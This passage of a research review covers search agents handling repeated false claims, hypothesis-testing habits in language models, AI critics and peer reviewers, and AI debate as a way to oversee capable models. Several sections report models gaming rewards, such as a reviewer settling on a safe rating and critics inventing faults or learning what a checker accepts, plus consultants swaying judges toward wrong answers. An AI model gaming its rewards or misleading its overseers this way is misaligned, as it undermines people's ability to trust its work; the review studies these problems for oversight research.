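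The usual training procedure would have cancelled out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. It scores each attempt at a question by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that question, and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of six attempts abstain and earn 0, while four are wrong and earn −0.1. The average is −0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.047, so each abstention scores +1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71. A penalty of 10 would multiply the average and the standard deviation by 100 and leave both scores unchanged. When the researchers tried this procedure with a penalty of 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered. They therefore subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

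### What the altered collections taught

The next table compares versions of the same Qwen model. The first two result columns cover only the questions that each version had answered correctly on the unaltered collection, and the other columns cover all questions.

| Training | False answer, one copy | False answer, eight copies | Reached evidence, eight copies | Correct, eight copies | Abstained, evidence deleted |
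|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Standard recipe | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Both stages | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

On the question about Hearst, the fully trained agent made three searches, moved from Flannery to Hearst, and found 1887. But it reached the primary evidence on only about a quarter of the questions with eight copies, and answered a sixth correctly. (It answered only 27% correctly on the unaltered collection.)

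Its abstentions are also a weak sign that the evidence is missing. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and on 27.8% when it was intact. If both situations were equally likely, an abstention would raise the probability that the evidence is missing from 50% to only 57%. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two situations better, with abstention rates of 52.5% and 25.0%, which would raise the probability to 68%.

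Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the lower rate of false answers. The new agent never sees the same passage twice while searching, but seven earlier agents given this feature still gave the false answer 60% to 75% of the time, and removing it from the new agent raised its rate only from 28.9% to 31.6%. The new agent also did about as well with two retrievers it had never used in training. Allowing the Search-R1 agent eight searches made almost no difference, because it still stopped after two. When the researchers forced it to make at least three, it reached the primary evidence about twice as often, on 29.5% of questions, but still gave the false answer 55.5% of the time. Retrieving the right document is therefore not always enough to prevent a false answer, as the experiments with planted answers also showed.

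The new agent gave the false answer 19.0% of the time when the copies came from the model that wrote the training copies, and 38.8% of the time when they came from a different model. Nearly all of this difference came from questions where the agent missed the primary evidence, so some of its caution probably depended on familiar phrasing.

The imitation stage mattered most. Without it, the agent gave the false answer 69.4% of the time, even with the new reward. Removing the penalty for wrong answers roughly halved how often the agent abstained when the evidence had been deleted, from 39.6% to 20.6% in comparable runs. But with eight false copies, it made no clear difference to remove the bonus for retrieving evidence, or to give full reward for correct answers reached without retrieving it. This is disappointing for search rewards, although the imitated searches had already taught the agent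 much of what the bonus encourages. A developer also needs to know the primary evidence for every training question, which is rarely possible for the claims that reviewers test.

### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

An agent can search again without testing its first answer. Another question in *EchoSpec* asks who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The right answer was Phil Hanseroth, but the false copies named his twin brother, Tim. The Search-R1 agent read the copies, searched for "Tim Hanseroth", saw that he did write songs for Carlile, and gave his name. The second search would have returned much the same results whichever brother wrote the song.

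The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 with a number game. He told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Somebody who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but still gets a "yes".

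*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had tried 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that fit the guess. A positive test can refute a guess that is too broad. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", 1-2-3 fits the guess but breaks the rule. The strategy works poorly in Wason's game because the rule is broader than nearly anything people guess. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also notes that people can solve such puzzles without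 setting out to disconfirm their guess.

The same distinction applies to a reviewer's claims. For "every service took place on schedule", the positive test is to check the dates in the service records, and one late service refutes the claim. For "these gearboxes fail only in cold weather", the positive test is to look at cold-weather failures, which cannot refute the claim, so the reviewer has to look for failures in summer. A search assistant told only to "look for disconfirming evidence" still has to work out which records could contain it.

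### Teaching models to test the opposite

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play Wason's game with 16 different rules, alternating between a guess and a test for 45 rounds. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups. In every set-up, most tests fitted the model's current guess. The share that did not fit ranged from about 12% to 42%.

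Set-ups that disproved their own guesses more often tended to find more rules, but other factors mattered too. Turning on written reasoning for Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the share of its tests that disproved a guess fell from about 33% to 12%. Most of the hidden rules were broad, as Wason's was, so the game favours tests that disprove a guess more than an ordinary investigation might.

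The researchers then tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a feature of the last triple and try one with the opposite feature. The second was to find two rules, one for triples called "DAX" and one for triples called "MED", so that a triple outside the original rule is an example of the other rule instead of a failure. Across the six set-ups with written reasoning, the success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. Without written reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first and fell to 13% with the second. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction to look for counterexamples will help every model, and tests in search agents had equally mixed results.

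To make the habit permanent, the researchers trained models to imitate the tests that a model had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, without showing them the instruction. Qwen3-32B, imitating its own tests, improved from 41% to 64% on rules it had not seen in training. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% by imitating the larger model. It reached 44% when the larger model had not been given the instruction, so part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

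The larger model also applied the habit to a different puzzle, in which it had to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Its success rate rose from 57% to 77%, though the untrained model reached 86% when given the instruction directly. The smaller model showed no clear gain on this puzzle but did improve on competition mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, its final score rose from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains in mathematics were small enough that they could be due to chance.

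The mathematics results are weaker evidence for a reviewer than they look, because each time the program signaled to the model that its answer was wrong. A reviewer needs an assistant that looks for evidence against an answer before anyone has refuted it. None of these experiments involved searching documents, so it is also unknown whether the behavior would carry over to a search agent.

### When finding no support becomes "refuted"

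Every test in Wason's game gets a "yes" or a "no", but a document search can also return nothing useful. An agent that treats that as a "no" makes the opposite error, rejecting a true claim too soon.

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, collected 718 claims from databases that experts maintain, such as that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The experts' records support 403 of the claims and refute 315. On the 406 claims about interactions between molecules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when given one abstract that the experts had used, and 52.2% when given five abstracts from a simple search instead. In both cases, the model called too many claims refuted because it had found no explicit support for them.

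This was partly due to the instructions, which defined "refuted" to include claims for which "a thorough search yields no evidence" of support, on the principle that whoever makes a scientific claim has to prove it. The model applied this rule even though it had only five abstracts, which are hardly a thorough search. In a similar situation, the agent in *EchoSpec* should instead abstain because the evidence is missing. An agent trained under one convention would therefore make systematic mistakes under the other.

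Finding no support for a claim is stronger evidence against it when the search is more thorough. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a quick search finds apparent support for 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favor of the claim being false, which raises that probability from 50% to 64%. If a thorough search finds support for 95% of true claims and still for 10% of false ones, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 95%. A verdict of "refuted" doesn't distinguish these cases, so a search assistant should report "this document contradicts the claim" separately from "these searches found no support", and list the searches.

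Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, an agent that records each relevant fact outside the model's working text, along with its source and a label for whether it supports the claim, counts against it or does neither. On a sample of 200 claims, a model that read these facts agreed with the experts 77% of the time, compared with 65% when it read the abstracts of the same papers and 70% when it read their full text where available. On all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the experts 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, but it used several times more computation.

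A small trained program decides when ProClaim has enough evidence. On the same sample of 200, agreement was 77% with this program and 65% when the researchers told the agent to use a fixed number of rounds. The program learned to call evidence sufficient when it was clear and unanimous. Eight copies of one false claim would also look unanimous, so this stopping rule could end a search when a reviewer needs it to continue. The researchers didn't test the rule on repeated claims.

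The main score also counts "uncertain" as wrong, so using it as a reward would bring back the incentive to guess. Of the 85 nuclear physics claims, the experts' records support 77. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 52% of the claims and abstained on 36%. An agent that always answered "supported", without opening any papers, would have scored 91%.

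## AI critics that help people find errors

Sometimes the evidence against a claim is in the document that makes it. A proof may skip a case, or a paper may report percentages that add up to 110. A *critic* is a language model that points out flaws in a text or program to help a person judge it. The person still has to decide whether each objection is sound, but that is usually easier than finding the flaw. A programmer might overlook a bug in line 12 but, once told that the line fails on an empty list, can test it in seconds.

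### From summaries to planted bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested at OpenAI whether critiques written by a model help people find errors. People read a summary on a given topic, such as a story's setting, and listed its flaws. Those who also saw eight critiques from a model listed about 50% more. Some of the extra objections could have been plausible but wrong, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw that the writer recorded. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

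The summary writers judged similar shares of objections valid, 71% from assisted readers and 73% from unassisted readers. But assisted readers raised more objections in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic's training around planted errors. Their model, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from this process:

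1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once, which keeps out the easy ones.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well on it.

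The planted bug serves as a gold set with one item. Contractors who know what the bug is can see at once which critiques caught it, and they agree more often about which critique is better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in an automatic evaluation by GPT-4. However, the gold set omits other bugs in the same code, and planted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

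Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more false alarms. To control this trade, a program generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

$$R + w \cdot n$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of comments and $w$ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose a critique with two comments has $R = 1.0$ and one with five comments has $R = 0.4$. At $w = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and at $w = 0.3$ the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can change $w$ without retraining the critic, though McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for the people using it.

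Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone included the fewest. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

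The researchers also ran the critic on answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters who worked without critiques. Persuasive critiques may have swayed some raters, but the critic probably did direct them to worse answers. Raters still had to check about four flagged answers to find each one with a serious problem.

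### Revisions, ratings and preferences as rewards

Planting bugs takes skilled labour. It takes less labour to score a critique by whether it leads to a better revision. One model answers a mathematics problem, the critic comments on the answer, and the first model revises it. A program can then check the revised answer.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (*Critique-RL*, 2025) found that this reward can make a critic too cautious or too aggressive. When they rewarded the critic only for a correct final answer, it learned to preserve right answers but got few wrong ones fixed. They then tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 when the final answer was wrong. With this reward, the critic got more wrong answers fixed but also caused more right answers to become wrong.

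A simplified example suggests why. Suppose an objection makes the first model fix half of its wrong answers and spoil half of its right ones, and the critic's estimate that an answer is wrong is $p$. Under the second reward, objecting pays off on average if

$$0.5p > 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The critic should therefore object even when it thinks the answer is probably right. If the penalty for spoiling a right answer equalled the reward for fixing a wrong one, the critic should object only when it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. Xi and colleagues addressed this by first training the critic to judge whether answers are right, then adding the reward for good revisions while still rewarding correct judgements.

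A critic can also reach a correct judgement through bad reasoning. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to imitate a stronger model, and it correctly judged 80.6% of answers to a set of competition problems. But revising the answers with its critiques raised their accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic's analysis was often superficial or mistaken even when its verdict was right, and its advice was vague. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. A further stage, which also rewarded successful revisions of wrong answers that the critic had flagged, raised it to 21.2%.

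A better revision also doesn't show that the critique found the flaw. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger model's answers on a test of following instructions. With 16 attempts at each task, the larger model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. The success rate was still 88.0% when the researchers reused, wherever they could, a critique that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain may therefore have come simply from revising, but they did not test revision without a critique. On a set of difficult science questions, however, these bad critiques eliminated the gain.

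Jin and colleagues used a critique for training only if it led to a correct revision and passed a check for relevance. This filter, like the other revision rewards, requires known answers, which exist for competition problems but for few of the claims that peer reviewers test.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, therefore rewarded a model that reviews scientific papers for agreeing with human ratings. For a human average of $s$ and a model rating of $\hat{s}$, the reward is

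$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the ratings move apart. Many papers in their data had averages between 5 and 6 out of 10. With $\sigma = 1$, a model that rated every paper 5.5 would earn at least 0.88 on all of those papers without reading them. Zeng and colleagues found that a model with no preliminary training did settle on ratings around 6, and that rewarding ratings alone produced generic reviews.

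Human ratings are also a noisy target. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

To make the reviews less generic, Zeng and colleagues added a reward for reviews that a judge model preferred to a reference review. A judge can favour thorough, well-written criticism whether or not it is true. McAleese and colleagues had noted the same problem with human judges, who may respond to style, be unable to verify obscure objections, and overlook what a critique has missed.

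Even a reward for completeness can encourage false alarms. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards its review agent for including a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. An agent that finds nothing wrong with a paper loses part of this reward unless it lists a weakness anyway.

### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

Kim and colleagues compared AI and human criticism of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They used the original human reviews and had three AI agents review the manuscripts as first submitted. The agents could read the supplementary files and any submitted code, and each could make up to five criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

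| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms about twice as often as the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it probably helped the AI in the last column, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typos.

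About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms made points that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the submitted code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had run. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed, and said that checking code this way takes too long to do regularly.

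But a second AI reviewer adds less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another and found that 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers wrote shorter lists, which produce fewer non-matching pairs for the same number of shared points. Still, all three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that humans had made. They often criticized the same part of the paper as the humans did, but for a different reason.

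Kim and colleagues also built an automatic version of their test, with a language model in place of the scientists. Allowing GPT-5.4 up to 15 criticisms instead of five raised its recall of good human criticisms from 26.6% to 42.3%. Precision rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%, so there was no sign of the trade-off seen with CriticGPT. However, the automatic judge seems lenient, because it approved 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists approved 60.0% in the original study.

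### Invented faults and checkable evidence

One objection is that a model told to find faults will invent them. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did, and some rewards don't penalize this. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the errors in a proof and grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching an expert's grade. If a proof deserves 0 because step 4 is wrong, a model that grades it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 2 still gets the full reward.

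To address this, they trained another model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the original reward by this model's score, so a critique with an invented error could no longer earn the full reward. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The same checking model produced the quality scores, so some of the improvement may reflect the critic learning what the checker accepts.

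Similar checks can make a null result more informative. The proofs that experts accepted as full solutions to recent competition problems had all passed 64 separate checks by the model. But those checks share the model's blind spots, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent checks.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reviews of scientific papers. Suppose an AI reviewer objects that researchers used their test data to choose a model. The paper's system, EquiReview-R, looks for the strongest evidence for and against the objection and records what would settle it. It then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the objection. After doing this for every objection, it searches for missed flaws, once without seeing the existing review and once with it.

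Zhang and colleagues tested EquiReview-R on 271 papers about AI. They compared it with E3, an earlier system designed to raise many issues, and with a version of E3 that used as much computation as EquiReview-R. Each of the two error columns shows the share of papers with at least one error of that type.

| System | Model calls per paper | Missed a major flaw | Kept an unsupported or overstated major objection | Objections per paper |
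|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with more computation | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

With more computation, E3 raised more objections, but they were no better supported. EquiReview-R roughly halved the share of papers with a bad major objection without missing more flaws. Without the step that checks existing objections, that share rose from 8.1% to 14.2%.

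They also compared papers containing an inserted flaw with nearly identical clean versions. E3 with more computation found 96.7% of the flaws and raised false concerns in 10.8% of the clean versions. EquiReview-R found 95.8% and raised false concerns in 3.3%. An objection from E3 was therefore about 9 times as likely for a flawed paper as for a clean one, and an objection from EquiReview-R about 29 times as likely. If one paper in ten had such a flaw, an objection would raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 50% with E3 and to 76% with EquiReview-R.

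EquiReview-R also decides when a review is finished. It declared the review finished for 142 of the 271 papers, but a further check found that eight of those reviews (5.6%) had missed a major flaw or left one unresolved. That check can miss flaws too, so the true figure is probably higher. All the judges in this study were versions of GPT-5.6. They often disagreed about whether an objection was major, and scientists might judge this differently.

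In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide a test that depends less on such judgements. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, ranging from a small change in a quoted figure to a statement that reversed a cited paper's conclusion. They also used a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. Their own system, Skepthical, must open cited papers to check citations, and it tests calculations with code and algebra software. The table shows the share of planted errors that some of the systems found in papers on astrophysics and machine learning (ML).

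| System | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, ML | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

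Claude Code could also have opened the cited astrophysics papers, but it never did, so requiring a critic to consult the evidence can work much better than merely allowing it. In machine learning, reading the sources made no clear difference, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training. Skepthical's overall lead also depends on how the other models are prompted. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical.

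OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 human reviews but found almost no errors, so learning to write like a reviewer was not enough here. Because the model is small, this result doesn't show whether a stronger one could learn to find errors by imitating reviewers.

On the clean copies, 2.8% of Skepthical's objections in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3.4% and 13% for GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt. Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. But Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to judge the mathematical objections, so they may have underestimated Skepthical's false alarms and overestimated those of the other systems.

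These results support the usual reply to the objection, which is to require critics to point to evidence that somebody can check. This works well for a misquoted source or a wrong sum, but less well when the critic says that something is missing, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often found. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, and supported this with a genuine quotation from the paper. The correction was elsewhere in the paper, with its own equation. One quotation can't establish that a paper doesn't mention something, so the critic would have to list the sections and files it searched, and a checker would have to search them again.

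Evidence also can't settle how much a flaw matters. The scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2's review correctly noted that a particle physics paper left out details needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who assessed the review called this omission irrelevant, because the research centre CERN keeps such details internally and nobody expects the researchers to publish them. A human reviewer from another field might make the same mistake, and the researchers could correct it in their reply, which a second model provides in AI debate.

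## AI debate with human judges

In AI *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads both sides and picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell which side's argument holds up against the other's objections. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. In 2018 nobody knew whether this was true when people judged arguments in ordinary language. The researchers had run only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

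Later studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

Using a search assistant that only looks for evidence against a claim is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the assistant always argues one side and nobody replies. Suppose it finds a body shop's bill and argues that a used car has been in an accident. In a debate, a second assistant would search on the seller's behalf and might point out that one digit of the registration number on the bill is wrong. Without the second assistant, the buyer has to notice the error alone. The main difference from consultancy is that a consultant is right half the time, while an assistant that attacks every claim is right as often as the claims are false, which may be much more or much less than half the time.

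### Arguing over a text the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Two models that had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Language-model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions.

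The debaters could quote the story, and a program compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without such evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out.

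An exact match proves that a quotation is in the text, but not that it represents the text fairly. AI reviewers of scientific papers have supported mistaken criticisms with genuine quotations, and a consultant can do the same. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the sentence that the first side left out. When human judges got a consultancy wrong, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. When they got a debate wrong, the debater with the right answer had usually argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. An opposing debater therefore helps only if it finds the right passage, so it needs a good search as much as the first debater does.

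Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Developers who select a one-sided assistant's arguments by how convincing users find them may therefore make those users' verdicts less accurate.

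Much of debate's advantage comes from the judge being unable to read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When a text was hidden, judges did better if they were given the text than if they were given a debate about it. A reviewer with one ten-page report would probably do better to read it. Debate is more useful when the evidence is spread over thousands of documents that the reviewer will never open.

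The second side may not need to reply to the first. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge, again a model, was nearly as accurate as after a real debate, where its accuracy was 77%. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly, or the judge gained little from the refutations. In both cases, most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

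### Debaters with no special sources

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters argued from what the model already knew, with no sources hidden from the judges and no program to verify quotations. The judges in five experiments were 507 people recruited online, who were not chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

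The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each pair had one true statement and one plausible false one. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government had paid for exploratory research and dropped the idea as unworkable.

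Each person judged a single topic, in these steps:

1. They chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. The researchers kept the numbers with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate of three rounds, with up to 100 words per side in each round, or questioned a consultant over three rounds.
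4. They chose between the statements again and gave their new confidence. (In one of the experiments, this last question was about a related pair of statements.)

In a debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers had told the participants not to look anything up, so the participants had to decide from the arguments alone.

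Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy took it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. These figures rest on 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant, and the rest of the 507 took part in the other experiments. The debate group happened to start ten points lower. Its final accuracy was only about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, which could be chance with groups this small. The answers that people changed are better evidence:

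| Help given | Started wrong, switched to right | Started right, switched to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 57 → 73 |

People who questioned a consultant were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. They seem to have followed the consultant, who was right half the time, and they ended up more confident than people who read a debate. The debate readers corrected a similar share of their wrong answers but abandoned far fewer of their right ones.

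An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing gives 50%. It is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study, though the two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to verified quotations. Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. In a larger group that included people from the discussion experiments, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

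The benefit may also extend beyond the statements debated. People were 50.6% accurate on the original pair before the debate, and 58.4% accurate when the final question was about a related pair. With 89 people, 58.4% is not clearly better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined individual answers into majority votes of three, and the accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the experiment where two to four people discussed the debate they had read, the discussion did not help, with 63.0% right before it and 62.2% after. These results favour having reviewers who share a case each record a verdict separately, though the researchers assembled the voting groups afterwards from people who had never met.

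Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be talked out of a right answer. Some models were also instructed to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the models were also told to revise the belief if they met strong enough reasons, so some may have been playing a role instead of weighing evidence.

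The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, which is a weakness of the whole study. The questions were also simple in form, whereas a reviewer usually has to combine many pieces of evidence. These experiments don't show whether debate would help with that.

### Retrieved evidence on one side or on both

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a reviewer's situation because its models argued from retrieved documents. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

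For each claim, the researchers used Google to collect accurate web pages supporting the true version and misinformation supporting the false one. The search results were short extracts, so GPT-4o expanded them into longer passages. A model therefore wrote some of the "source" text. GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant, who could cite these passages. The judges could ask questions but not open the sources.

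The researchers picked 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19 from 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates in total.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
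| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap could be chance. Mainstream judges corrected about the same share of their wrong answers after debates (43%) as after consultancies (42%), but they kept 87% of their right answers after debates and only 64% after consultancies. As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, an opposing voice mainly stopped people from abandoning right answers and did little to help them correct wrong ones.

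The comparison is seriously flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. Every judge did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged. The chosen judges' accuracy before any help was only two points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the 10 points probably comes from this selection.

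The consultancy results don't depend on that comparison, and they measure overreliance directly. The table shows how often judges ended up right:

| Consultant's position | Judge started right | Judge started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | 49.3% | 18.9% |

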